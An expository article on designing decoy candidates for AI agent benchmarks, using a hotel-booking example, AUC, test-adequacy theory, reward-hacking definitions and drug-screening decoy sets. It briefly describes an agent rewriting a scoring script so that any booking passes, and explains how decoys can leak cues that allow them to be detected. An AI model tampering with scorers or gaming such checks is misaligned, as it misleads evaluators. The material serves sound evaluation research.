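# Building Decoys That Match an Agent's Visible Signal but Fail the Hidden Objective

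## What a decoy is and what it tests

A decoy is a candidate answer that looks as good as a correct one on everything an AI agent can readily compare, but fails the criterion that counts. An agent here is a language model that works through a task on its own by searching, calling tools and writing files. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmark builders plant decoys to find out whether an agent pursues the task's purpose or only the score, checklist or test it can see.

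On most tasks, the intended goal and its usual stand-in go together, so ordinary success cannot show which one an agent is pursuing. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward during training, so no training score could have shown which one the agent had learned. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. In goal misspecification, by contrast, the goal given to the model is itself an imperfect proxy for the intended one. A decoy separates the intended goal from its usual stand-in in a choice between candidates, as moving the coin did in navigation.

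### The hotel example

Suppose a traveller asks a booking agent for a double room in Porto on Friday night for no more than €150, with a guest rating of at least 8.5. Three weeks earlier, in the same message thread, she had asked for a restaurant with no steps at the door because she uses a wheelchair. The agent can read the whole thread and open each hotel's page, where a line near the bottom describes the entrance.

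| Candidate | Price | Rating | Entrance | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | €140 | 8.8 | Level, with a lift | Genuine solution |
| Hotel B | €140 | 8.8 | Nine steps, no ramp or lift | Decoy |
| Hotel C | €210 | 7.4 | Nine steps, no ramp or lift | Random wrong answer |

The visible signal is the set of features the agent can use to rate a candidate, which here are price and rating. In other tasks it may be a validation score or a set of runnable tests. The hidden objective is the criterion the benchmark scores, which here is whether the room is within the stated limits and this traveller can get into it. "Hidden" means only that the agent does not receive this criterion as a score. The agent can normally work it out from the task and its evidence, and an item is unfair if the agent can't.

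Hotel A is a genuine solution because it satisfies both the visible signal and the hidden objective. Hotel B matches Hotel A on the visible signal but fails the hidden objective. This is possible only because hotels with the same price and rating can still differ at the door.

The discriminating evidence is the information that separates the hotels. Here it consists of the old message about the wheelchair and the line about the entrance. An agent needs both to know which hotel to choose. If it doesn't know about the wheelchair, it has no reason to mind the nine steps, and it can't tell which hotel has them unless it opens the pages.

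### What a decoy is not

Hotel C is also wrong, but an agent that ignores access will still reject it on price. That rejection only confirms that the agent can compare prices.

Without the old message, Hotel B is as good an answer as Hotel A, and a benchmark that still marks it wrong penalises the agent for failing to guess. The item is ambiguous because no evidence settles it. The same thing happens if the message stays but neither hotel describes its entrance. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 130 phone tasks with a simulated user, classifies every detail that a request leaves out by whether the user's activity history settles it or only the user can supply it. If somebody asks for a table at "my usual restaurant", past reservations identify the restaurant but not the size of tomorrow's party. An agent that can ask the user can still find that out, but the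 item then tests whether it asks. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), which covers map assistants, similarly keeps only those unstated needs that can be recovered and evaluated.

In an exploit, the agent finds the script that scores bookings and rewrites it so that any booking passes. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, classes this as tampering, because the agent changes what the benchmark measures without improving the solution. With a decoy, the measurement stays intact and the agent's answer fails it. Thaman also records exploits separately from correctness, since one run can include both an exploit and a correct answer. For example, an agent that rewrote the script might still have booked Hotel A.

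### Do visible scores and intended goals really come apart?

They do, though the headline numbers need careful reading. The best agent that Ning and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 91.6% on carrying out the required operations but fully succeeded on only 47.7% of tasks. Part of that gap arises because a task succeeds only if every criterion passes, and the average task has about five, so one ordinary slip can fail the whole task. Some criteria also depend on details that the agent could learn only by asking. On choices that the history could settle, the measure closest to the hotel case, the agent scored 76.3%. That is still about 15 points below its score for carrying out the operations, without regard to how this user would want them done.

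*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) is closer to the hotel example. Its 205 scenarios each pair a simple request with a requirement that the agent can discover in its surroundings, and 33 of them concern accessibility. In one, a user with impaired vision wants help setting up video calls, and a good answer includes larger fonts and a high-contrast mode, though the user mentioned neither. The best of 16 models satisfied every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. This result is a poor guide to how often agents fail in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one frontier model failed it. They also required at least one to pass it, so the requirements were possible to find.

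The same divergence occurs in programming, where *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between a program's pass rate on tests the agent can see and its pass rate on hidden tests.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of delivery, shopping and travel tasks, includes decoys. It places the right product alongside others that satisfy the literal request but violate a preference the agent can infer from the user's past behaviour. In failed runs from two DeepSeek models, the agents often fell back on highly rated or popular items.

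### What choosing the decoy shows

Suppose the agent books Hotel B. It may have seen the wheelchair message and still chosen on price and rating, or it may never have gone back through the thread. It may have read both the message and the line about the steps but failed to connect them. It may also have guessed, since an agent choosing at random between two hotels that match on everything it considered will pick the decoy half the time. The booking looks the same in every case. It also doesn't show that the agent knew about the steps, so it isn't evidence of bad intent.

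These explanations match observed failures. Ning and colleagues labelled failed runs from two models by hand and found that the agent sometimes never recognised a preference as something to decide, and sometimes recognised it but inferred it wrongly from the history.

The main explanation seems to vary considerably between benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave models the user's true preferences, scores improved, but the DeepSeek and Claude families reached only 52.7 and 51.2 out of 100, and most other families stayed under 50. Missing information cannot account for most of those failures. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Ask Now, Use Later*. Their agents face later tasks that depend on a preference the user never volunteers, and supplying that preference raised accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 points across eight models.

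Some of this contrast comes from how Wu and colleagues built their items. They kept a test only if an agent that had the preference passed it and an agent without the preference failed it, so before the experiment began they had already removed most tests that informed agents fail. An observer can't tell from one wrong booking which of the two explanations is right. That requires control conditions, such as rerunning the test with the evidence given directly to the agent.

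### Four requirements for a usable decoy

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only when succeeding on the test requires that capability. This means a decoy must be matched, wrong, free of leakage, and detectable at a known difficulty.

A decoy is matched when the visible signal gives no reason to reject it. If Hotel B had a rating of 7.9, an agent could reject it for failing the stated request and get credit for considering access without having done so. The decoy has to match on everything the agent might compare, which can include much more than a headline number. In the data-science benchmark *Ambig-DS* (2026), for example, the decoy is a false version of the column that a model should learn to predict. It has the same distribution of values as the true column, and the builders also tried to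 make it equally predictable from the other columns.

A decoy must also be indisputably wrong. If Hotel B turns out to have a ramp at the side door, the agent that chose it made a good booking, but the benchmark records a failure. Chen and colleagues prohibit borderline cases for this reason. When the unstated preference is for card-based games, they count chess as a good distractor and Catan as a bad one, because somebody could argue that Catan involves cards.

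The more closely a decoy resembles a genuine solution, the greater the risk that it is one. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) prioritises wrongness over resemblance. Every decoy must break the constraints on the finished solution. Ideally it also looks valid in a half-finished solution, but the generator relaxes this preference after repeated failed attempts.

Leakage is any cue that lets an agent pick out decoys without the discriminating evidence. If the builder made each decoy by adding a sentence about stairs to an ordinary hotel page, decoy pages would always be longer. An agent could then score perfectly by booking the hotel with the shorter page, without considering wheelchair access. Rules meant to make items harder can also leak. The instructions that Chen and colleagues use to generate environments keep the right product out of the first five merchants on the list and prevent its merchant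 from having the highest rating. These rules defeat an agent that picks the top result, but a model that had learned the pattern could rule out several merchants without looking at the user's history.

The remaining requirement concerns detection difficulty, which is how often a solver of given ability tells the decoy from the genuine solution, or how much effort that takes. A decoy can't separate good agents from poor ones if every agent finds the evidence at once or if none can find it. And if the difficulty is unknown, a 40% failure rate could mean that the agents were careless or that the evidence was too well hidden. The paired check by Wu and colleagues shows only that an agent can pass with the evidence and tends to fail without it, not how hard the evidence is to find. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter approach that question through human review, in which two independent experts confirm that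 an agent can discover each requirement without arbitrary tricks.

### AUC and the level of chance

Checks on matching and on leakage both measure how well something can tell genuine solutions from decoys, usually with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC can be explained more simply in terms of pairs, without describing the curve.

Take one genuine solution and one decoy, Hotel A and Hotel B, and have a classifier give each a number for how likely it is to be genuine. If Hotel A gets the higher number, the classifier has ranked the pair correctly. The AUC is the probability of a correct ranking when somebody draws the genuine solution and the decoy at random, with a tie counting as half:

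AUC = P(genuine solution scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

*The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) established this reading for medical diagnosis, where the area is the probability that a rater judges a randomly chosen diseased patient more likely to have the disease than a randomly chosen healthy one.

A classifier that sees only price and rating gives Hotels A and B the same score. Every such pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing would average. With more candidates, the calculation covers every pair of a genuine hotel and a decoy. Suppose two genuine hotels score 0.9 and 0.4 and two decoys score 0.6 and 0.3. The classifier ranks three of the four pairs correctly but puts the 0.6 decoy above the 0.4 hotel, so the AUC is 0.75.

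Random guessing gives an expected AUC of 0.5 whatever the mix of candidates, but an agent's chance of picking a genuine solution at random depends on that mix. With one genuine solution among four hotels, it is 25%. An AUC far below 0.5 also means that the decoy can be detected. A classifier with an AUC of 0.1 ranks the decoy above the genuine solution in nine pairs out of ten, so reversing its rankings gives a detector with an AUC of 0.9.

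What counts as a good value therefore depends on what the classifier sees. The classifier should score near 0.5 when it sees only the visible signal, and much better when it has the discriminating evidence and can use it.

Unmatched pairs can greatly inflate a classifier's score. Nariya, Mills and colleagues (2023), in *Paired evaluation of machine-learning models characterizes effects of confounders and outliers*, trained models to predict which breast cancer cell lines respond to a drug, and estimated the AUC as the fraction of pairs that a model ranked correctly. When they counted only pairs from the same tumour subtype instead of all usable pairs, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.77 for the drug alpelisib and from 0.70 to 0.45 for Torin2, because the models had partly learned to recognise the subtype. For palbociclib, where response was much less related to subtype, the AUC fell only from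 0.86 to 0.85.

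## Deciding whether a decoy can exist

A builder can make a decoy only if some wrong candidate matches a right one on the visible signal. Some tasks have no such candidate, so checking for one before trying to write a decoy saves work. For example, if every hotel in Porto at €140 with a rating of 8.8 had a level entrance, the listings would contain no Hotel B.

### The condition

Let X be the set of feasible candidates: those the agent could submit or the builder could put in front of it. For a candidate x, write s(x) for its visible signal, such as the pair (€140, 8.8), and h(x) for its verdict on the hidden objective, pass or fail. A decoy for a genuine solution x* exists exactly when

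some x in X has s(x) = s(x*) and h(x) = fail.

If h is a function of s on X, candidates with the same visible signal always get the same verdict, so X contains no decoy. Otherwise, at least two candidates have the same signal but get different verdicts. The one that fails is a decoy for the one that passes, provided that both meet the visible requirements. For example, two hotels with the same signal don't provide a decoy if both exceed the traveller's price limit, because the agent will reject both.

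Exact ties are rare when the signal is a measured number such as a validation score, so the builder sets a tolerance ε and looks for a wrong candidate with |s(x) − s(x*)| ≤ ε. If the signal has several parts, each gets its own tolerance, perhaps €5 on price and 0.1 on rating. The tolerance should be small enough that the gap gives the agent no good reason to prefer either candidate.

A tolerance can also create decoys that aren't worth having. Suppose the hidden objective required only a rating of at least 8.5, and the agent could see the rating. Then h is a function of s, so no exact decoy exists, but with a tolerance of 0.1, a hotel rated 8.45 matches one rated 8.55 and fails. The agent can reject it by reading the rating. The remedy is to also require the decoy to fail by a clear margin. If the hidden objective is a number that changes by at most L for each unit of s, a decoy whose signal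 is within ε of its genuine partner's can be worse by at most Lε.

Closeness between programs has to be measured by their behaviour. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses two approximate forms of equivalence. The first requires that two programs seldom disagree on inputs drawn from a given distribution. The second requires that they agree on every input in a finite evaluation set, which anyone can check by running both. A programming decoy agrees with the correct program on the finite set (the visible tests) but disagrees with it too often on the wider distribution to count as equivalent.

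Random tests quickly eliminate many such programs. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of passing 20 independent random tests, and about 0.5% of passing 50. Most wrong programs that pass heavy random testing fail only on rare inputs.

### Two worked examples

A Boolean function of three inputs, each 0 or 1, returns 0 or 1 for each of the 2³ = 8 input combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. If the correct function returns 1 when at least two inputs are 1, and the visible tests cover 000, 001, 010, 011 and 111, then a function that passes must match the correct one on those five combinations but can return either value on 100, 101 and 110. So 2³ = 8 functions pass, and 7 of them are decoys. Testing another combination halves the number of functions that pass, so six tests leave three decoys, seven leave one and eight leave none.

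We can keep the same five tests but allow only functions whose output depends only on how many inputs are 1. The count can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. The five tests happen to include a row for every count, so no wrong function passes them all.

The polynomial case works in the same way, except that the candidates are infinite in number. Suppose the correct program computes x² and the visible tests check it at 1, 2 and 3. If the candidates are polynomials of degree two or less, there is no decoy. The difference between two of them also has degree two or less, and a non-zero polynomial of that degree can't be zero at three points. Once the builder admits cubics, however,

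x² + a(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes for every value of a, because the added term is zero at each test. At x = 4 the term equals a × 3 × 2 × 1, so the program is off by 6a. With a = 1 it returns 22 where the right answer is 16.

Whether that program is a decoy still depends on the hidden objective. Between 1 and 3, its error never exceeds 0.385. If the benchmark scores only inputs in that range and allows errors below 0.5, the cubic is an acceptable answer and not a decoy.

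| Candidates | Visible tests | Wrong candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 Boolean functions of three inputs | Five rows | 7 |
| The 16 that depend only on the number of 1s | The same five rows | 0 |
| Polynomials of degree two or less | x = 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| Polynomials of degree three or less | x = 1, 2, 3 | One for every non-zero a |
| Polynomials of degree three or less | x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |

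Enlarging the candidate set X can only add decoys, since every old tied pair is still there. If the builder instead adds a measurement to the signal s, some ties may break but no new ones can form, so this can only remove decoys. The builder therefore has to fix both X and s before determining whether the task has decoys.

The signal includes both the choice of test inputs and the way each result is judged. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's result on a test is right. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl point out in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (2011) that an oracle may observe only some of a program's outputs and so miss faults in the others. If an oracle checks the price a booking program returns but not the reservation it writes, a program that reserves the wrong night can pass on every possible input.

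### When tests leave no decoys

Software testers want tests that no wrong program can pass, so a builder can use their theory to determine when decoys are impossible. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that suitable tests can show that a program has no errors, contrary to the common view that testing can only reveal errors. Their theorem concerns a test criterion, which is a rule for choosing tests, such as "run every statement at least once".

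Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, explain the two properties that the theorem needs. A criterion is reliable if any program that passes one of its allowed test sets passes all of them. It is valid if, for every error, some allowed test set reveals that error. Suppose a program passes one allowed set. If the criterion is reliable, the program passes every allowed set. If the criterion is also valid, an error would make the program fail at least one of those sets, so the program must be correct.

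Reliability or validity alone is a weak guarantee. Zhu and colleagues report a result of Weyuker and Ostrand that any criterion has at least one of the two for any given program. A wrong program either passes every allowed test set, which makes the criterion reliable, or fails at least one, which makes it valid. Either kind of program can be a decoy, but the second kind may stop passing when the tests change. The cubic with a = 1 always passes if the rule says to test 1, 2 and 3. If the rule allows any three different whole numbers from 1 to 10, the cubic passes only one of the 120 possible test sets, so a builder who redraws the visible tests for each run would lose the decoy almost every time.

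Common code coverage rules do not exclude decoys. In *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs*, Morell and Hamlet (1981) give a program meant to return the larger of a and b. If a is greater than b it returns a, and otherwise it returns −a. Tests on (1, −1) and (−1, 1) run every statement, branch and path, and both correctly return 1. On (1, 2), however, the program returns −1 instead of 2. An agent whose visible signal was full coverage and two passing tests would have no reason to reject it.

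The closest match to the decoy condition is test adequacy, which Budd and Angluin analysed in 1982. Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, define it relative to a set X of alternative programs. A test set is adequate for a program P if every program in X that agrees with P on the tests is equivalent to P. When P is correct, a decoy is a wrong program that agrees with P on the visible tests, so those tests are adequate relative to X exactly when X contains no decoy.

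For a finite X, an adequate test set always exists, because the builder could add, for each wrong program, one input on which it differs from the correct one. Often far fewer tests will do. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) bounds the expected number by the logarithm of the number of candidates, and in the Boolean example eight tests are enough to identify the correct function among 256 = 2⁸. But some cases need many more tests than the expected number. Decoys are hardest to rule out when each is wrong in a different small place. For example, if the correct program returns 0 everywhere and each of a thousand alternatives returns 1 on a different single input, every test removes at most one alternative.

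In some restricted classes of programs, a builder cannot plant a decoy after showing the agent a single well-chosen test. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) studies simple LISP programs that can only pick parts out of an input and pair them up. If every basic item in the input has a different label, the output shows where each piece came from. One such input distinguishes a program from all the others in the class, provided that the programs are defined on that input and don't take anything apart and rebuild it needlessly.

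Budd and colleagues also show that a guarantee for a small candidate set need not hold for a larger one. They give two decision tables, programs that look up an action from the answers to four yes-or-no conditions. Eight of the 16 possible inputs are enough to distinguish the first table from every mutant (a copy with one entry changed) that behaves differently from it. The second table passes all eight tests but behaves differently from the first on the input no, no, yes, no. It isn't one of the mutants, so tests can rule out all of them without ruling it out.

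With no limit on the candidates, a finite set of tests may never be adequate. However many inputs are used to test x², the builder can add a term that is zero at all of them. An agent or builder who can write arbitrary code can more simply write a program that stores the right answers to the visible tests and returns something else for every other input. So some decoy nearly always exists in ordinary programming tasks. The stored-answer program is a poor decoy because anyone who reads it will see the trick. It is harder for the builder to find a wrong program that looks like an honest attempt.

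### Why no general method can settle it

An adequate test set can exist without the builder having a way to find it. To know that a candidate is a decoy, the builder has to know that it isn't equivalent to the correct program, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

Turing showed that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. It follows that no algorithm can always decide whether a program is equivalent to x². Take any program M and write a program Q that, on input x, runs M for x steps, then returns x² + 1 if M has stopped and x² otherwise. Q always finishes because it stops running M after x steps. It equals x² on every whole number exactly when M never stops, so an algorithm that could always decide whether Q is equivalent to x² would solve the halting problem. If M stops at step one million,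 Q passes every test below a million and is wrong from there on.

Correspondingly, Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no computable strategy can produce a reliable test set for every program. He calls a test set reliable if it exposes an error whenever the program has one, which is a stronger requirement than Goodenough and Gerhart's consistency. Budd and colleagues argue that, conversely, a method that automatically generated adequate tests would also decide whether two programs are equivalent, since one could run both on the tests and compare the results. They conclude that the tester must choose the set of alternatives carefully.

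These results matter less to a builder than they might seem to, because a builder only needs to show that a candidate is wrong, and one valid input on which it gives the wrong answer proves that. Only the claim that a candidate is equivalent to the correct program can remain unsettled forever, which is a problem for anyone who makes wrong programs by small random changes. A builder who has searched for a failing input without success should discard the candidate, since it may well be correct.

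### Unhackable proxies

A similar-looking question arises in research on reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to collect reward. The designer's proxy reward may differ from the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of proxy and true rewards hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

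Both changes in that definition must be strict, so ties don't count. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each room cleaned, and the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. The pair is unhackable because any change that gains a proxy point gains at least one room and can lose at most the kitchen. But cleaning only the attic and bedroom scores 2 on the proxy, the same as cleaning all three rooms, while the true rewards are 2 and 3. If the hidden objective is a clean house, the robot that skips the kitchen is a decoy, so a proof of unhackability doesn't rule out decoys.

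Hackability doesn't guarantee a decoy either. Suppose X contains only two candidates, a genuine solution that scores 1 on the proxy and a wrong one that scores 2. The proxy is hackable because moving to the wrong candidate raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward, but there is no decoy because the two proxy scores differ. This pair is a fair test of whether an agent will turn down a better score, but the visible signal favours the wrong answer instead of leaving the choice open.

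Skalse and colleagues' concept of a simplification comes closer to a decoy. A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it keeps every tie, never reverses a strict preference, and ties at least one pair of policies that differ in true reward. Every simplification is unhackable, but if the pass mark falls between the true rewards of such a pair, the worse policy is a decoy. They also prove that a simplification other than a constant proxy exists whenever there are finitely many policies, at least two, and no two have the same true reward.

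Their best-known result is that unhackable proxies hardly exist. It applies to finite environments where rewards depend only on the current state and action. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, if one can vary every action probability slightly in any direction), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if at least one is constant over all the policies or both rank all the policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. The result holds for the set of all randomised policies, and for the set of policies whose expected reward is within any fixed distance of the best. It does not hold for finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two policies in a finite set differ in how often they visit states and take actions, every true reward has a non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently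 from the true reward.

Randomising can turn a tie on the proxy into a reversal. In the cleaning example, "attic and kitchen" and "attic only" both have a proxy reward of 1, with true rewards of 2 and 1. If the robot cleans only the attic nine times in ten and cleans the attic and bedroom the tenth time, its expected proxy and true rewards are both 1.1. Compared with "attic and kitchen", the proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.1, so the pair of rewards is hackable once randomising is allowed. A benchmark that offers a fixed list of finished candidates does not allow this mixing, so it cannot turn a tie into a reversal this way.

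*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition of hackability from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition concerns the result of full optimisation, whereas a decoy needs only one tie between two candidates. Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Similarly, a decoy may exist that no agent would ever come across or choose.

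### Evidence that the agent can reach

A decoy test needs a tied pair, but that alone doesn't make it fair. Let e(x) be everything the agent can find out about a candidate beyond the visible signal, such as the line about the hotel's entrance. If the genuine solution and the decoy also have the same e, the agent can't tell them apart. If the two are shown in random order, any strategy for choosing between them picks the genuine solution with probability 1/2.

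A decoy can therefore exist only if the verdict is not a function of s alone. Among the candidates shown, the verdict must also be a function of s and e combined, and the agent must be able to learn that function from the task. In the hotel example, the agent could learn it from the old message about the wheelchair.

The cubic shows how easily a builder can miss this. If the agent sees only the values 1, 4 and 9, nothing in the task makes the cubic wrong. A sensible agent will probably guess x² because it is simpler, but an item that marks the cubic wrong measures a preference for simple formulas. If the task also says that x is the side of a square plot and the program should return its area, the agent can work out that the answer at 4 is 16. Some benchmarks leave out the deciding evidence on purpose to see whether the agent notices, but they can't then score its choice as right or wrong.

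### A procedure for the designer

The steps below use the square plot, with visible tests at sides of 1, 2 and 3 metres.

1. **List what s measures.** Include everything that the agent can readily compare: test results, running time, program length, stated requirements. Write down how the tests judge an output, because a loose check leaves more room for decoys than the number of tests suggests. Then state X and write h as a pass or a fail.

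2. **Search for a tied pair.** Bergadano and Gunetti's method for generating tests also works as a search for decoys. It finds an alternative program that agrees with the correct one on the current tests, then looks for an input on which the two differ. If it finds one, it adds that input to the tests, and otherwise it drops the alternative as equivalent. It repeats this until no alternative is left. A decoy builder can stop at the first alternative with a distinguishing input, and should keep that input out of the visible tests, since it proves that the decoy is wrong. If the search ends with nothing, the candidate set contains no decoy, but only if the equivalence check was exact. Bergadano and Gunetti's own implementation stops looking for a difference after a time limit, so it can discard a wrong program as equivalent.

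3. **If there is no tied pair, change one of three things.** For the square plot, a search among quadratics finds nothing. The builder can enlarge the candidate set to include cubics. Or the builder can weaken the signal by hiding the test at 3, after which x² + a(x − 1)(x − 2) passes and is off by 2a at x = 3. The remaining option is to change the task. Suppose the program must return a price, at €1 per square metre for the first nine and €2 for each one after that. Every visible test still gives 1, 4 and 9, but a plot with sides of 4 metres now costs 9 + 2 × 7 = €23, and plain x² returns 16. The old correct answer has become the decoy. This is often the best of the three changes, because x² is a program that a careless agent might really write, whereas the cubic has no purpose except to pass the tests. In search and planning tasks, a builder can make the same kind of change by adding a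 constraint.

4. **Check the evidence again after every change.** In the priced version, the sentence about the €2 rate is what makes x² wrong. If the builder edits it out while shortening the task, the tied pair is still there, and the item has turned into a guess.

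## Matching decoys on measured properties

A builder can pick one decoy like Hotel B by hand, but a benchmark needs hundreds, which have to be found by rule. The usual rule is property matching, which means choosing wrong candidates with the same measured properties as the genuine solutions. Chemists have done this on a very large scale to test drug-screening software, and other researchers have measured how it went wrong.

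### The procedure

The builder starts with the list of properties that the visible signal measures, which for hotels includes price, rating, page length and number of photos. The builder then gathers a large pool of wrong candidates, in this case hotels with steps at the door. For each genuine solution, the builder looks for candidates that match it exactly on yes-or-no properties, such as free breakfast, and within a tolerance on numbers, such as price. If several qualify, the builder picks one at random. If none does, the builder can enlarge the pool, drop that genuine solution or widen the tolerance, which is the easiest option but does the most harm.

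The last step is to check balance, which is how closely the two groups agree overall. The standardized mean difference measures this for one property:

d = (mean of genuine solutions − mean of decoys) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. Dividing by the typical spread puts euros and rating points on the same scale. Statisticians often accept an absolute value below 0.1.

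Suppose a builder has level-entrance hotels for many travellers with different budgets, and matches hotels with entrance steps to those hotels on price and rating only. The table gives invented means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Property | Genuine hotels | Whole pool | d before | Matched decoys | d after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €140 (20) | €120 (30) | 0.78 | €139 (21) | 0.05 |
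| Rating | 8.80 (0.30) | 8.50 (0.40) | 0.85 | 8.78 (0.30) | 0.07 |
| Words on page | 400 (100) | 300 (100) | 1.00 | 310 (100) | 0.90 |

Matching balanced the two groups of hotels on price and rating but barely changed the difference in page length, which the builder had not listed as a property to match. If a property follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, ranking the hotels by it gives an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference in means divided by that shared standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A d of 0.1 gives an AUC of 0.53, which is close to chance. Page length has a d of 0.90, which gives 0.74, so an agent could do quite well by always preferring the longer page.

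Balance on each property separately isn't enough. Take 100 genuine hotels and 100 decoys with these prices and ratings:

| | Rating 8.6 | Rating 9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| €120 | 50 genuine | 50 decoys |
| €150 | 50 decoys | 50 genuine |

The genuine hotels and the decoys both have an average price of €135 and an average rating of 8.8, with the same spreads, so d is 0 for both properties. But anyone who looks at price and rating together can identify every genuine hotel, because each is either cheap with the lower rating or expensive with the higher one. No decoy in the table has the same price and rating as any genuine hotel. This happens when a builder adjusts group averages instead of matching individual hotels.

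Matching each hotel on both properties at once prevents this, though tolerances can leave smaller joint differences. The builder should also train a classifier on all the listed properties and check that its AUC is near 0.5 on held-out hotels. The classifier must be able to model interactions between properties, because one that only adds a weighted price and a weighted rating would score exactly 0.5 on this table even though the joint difference is there.

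### Drug screening and DUD

Most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, called the target or receptor. A molecule that binds to it is called a ligand, or an active. Docking programs try to predict binding from the shapes of the molecule and the protein. A program tries thousands of placements of the molecule in a particular region of the protein, then scores how well each one fits (Pereira, Caffarena and dos Santos, 2016, *Boosting Docking-based Virtual Screening with Deep Learning*).

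To test a docking program, researchers mix known ligands with decoys and check whether the ligands score better. Random molecules make poor decoys because docking scores tend to favour large molecules, so a program tested against random molecules will look good on any protein whose ligands are large. Here, size is part of the visible signal and binding is the hidden objective.

The Directory of Useful Decoys, or DUD, was an early attempt to remove this advantage. It has 40 receptors, 2,950 ligands and 95,316 decoys. Its builders matched decoys to ligands on five properties: molecular weight, preference for oil over water, number of rotatable bonds, and the numbers of hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors. They also needed decoys that didn't bind, but they couldn't test so many molecules in a laboratory. Instead, they required each decoy to differ in structure from the ligands, which made it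 less likely to bind.

Chemists usually measure structural similarity by comparing molecules' fingerprints, which are lists of the small fragments each molecule contains. The Tanimoto coefficient is the number of fragments two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one molecule has six fragments, another has five and they share three, the coefficient is 3 / (6 + 5 − 3), or 0.375.

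DUD's first fault was that it didn't match decoys to ligands on net charge. According to Mysinger, Carchia and colleagues (2012), in *Directory of Useful Decoys, Enhanced (DUD-E)*, 42% of DUD's ligands carry a net charge but only 15% of its decoys do. Over the whole set, guessing that charged molecules are ligands gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.42 − 0.15) / 2, or about 0.64.

Another fault was in the data files. Pereira and colleagues report that a problem with the recorded partial charges, which describe how charge is distributed over a molecule's atoms, made it trivial to tell ligands from decoys. They used a version in which Armstrong and colleagues had corrected the charges. Better-matched molecules would not have helped, because the error was in the data describing them. A programming benchmark could have the same fault if its builder formatted correct programs with one tool and decoys with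 another.

DUD also contained decoys that do bind. DUD-E's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes the old limit on similarity as "in retrospect, far too generous".

### DUD-E's stricter rule

DUD-E, which replaced DUD, covers 102 proteins, with 22,886 actives and over a million decoys. Mysinger and colleagues added net charge to the matched properties and made the matching adapt to each ligand. For each ligand, their program searches ZINC, a database of purchasable compounds, for molecules whose six matched properties fall within a set range of the ligand's. It can use seven range widths and aims to collect 3,000 to 9,000 candidates. It ranks these by similarity to the closest of the protein's ligands and keeps the least similar 25%. After removing duplicates, it draws 50 decoys at random.

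The 25% rule came from a study of "warheads", chemical groups that are critical for binding to a particular protein. A decoy with the right warhead may well be a ligand. For three proteins, a fixed similarity limit let through 39%, 53% and 96% of the candidates with warheads, while the 25% rule let through 0.2%, 0% and 5.8%.

Docking results also improved. For thymidine kinase, the new decoys raised the score from 1% to 32% on a version of the AUC that gives more weight to the top of the ranking and sets chance at 0%. Some of that gain was a proper correction, because the program had previously lost points for ranking real binders highly. But Mysinger and colleagues acknowledge that the greater dissimilarity could also inflate results.

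The matching itself was uneven. Mysinger (2012), in *Ligand Desolvation in Molecular Docking (How, Why, and With What?)*, lists the mean and standard deviation of each property for every protein, which is enough to calculate d. These are absolute values for three of the proteins, after matching:

| Protein | Molecular weight | Hydrogen-bond donors | Net charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenosine A2A receptor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
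| Thrombin | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| GAR transformylase | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Thrombin's ligands weigh 490 daltons on average and its decoys 436. By the bell-curve formula, weight alone would give an AUC of about 0.75. The error can go the other way when ligands are unusually light. Farnesyl diphosphate synthase's ligands average 292 daltons and its decoys 311. Both mismatches probably occur because unusual ligands have few close matches, so the program widens its windows, and most of the extra candidates come from the crowded middle of the database.

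### Models that never saw the protein

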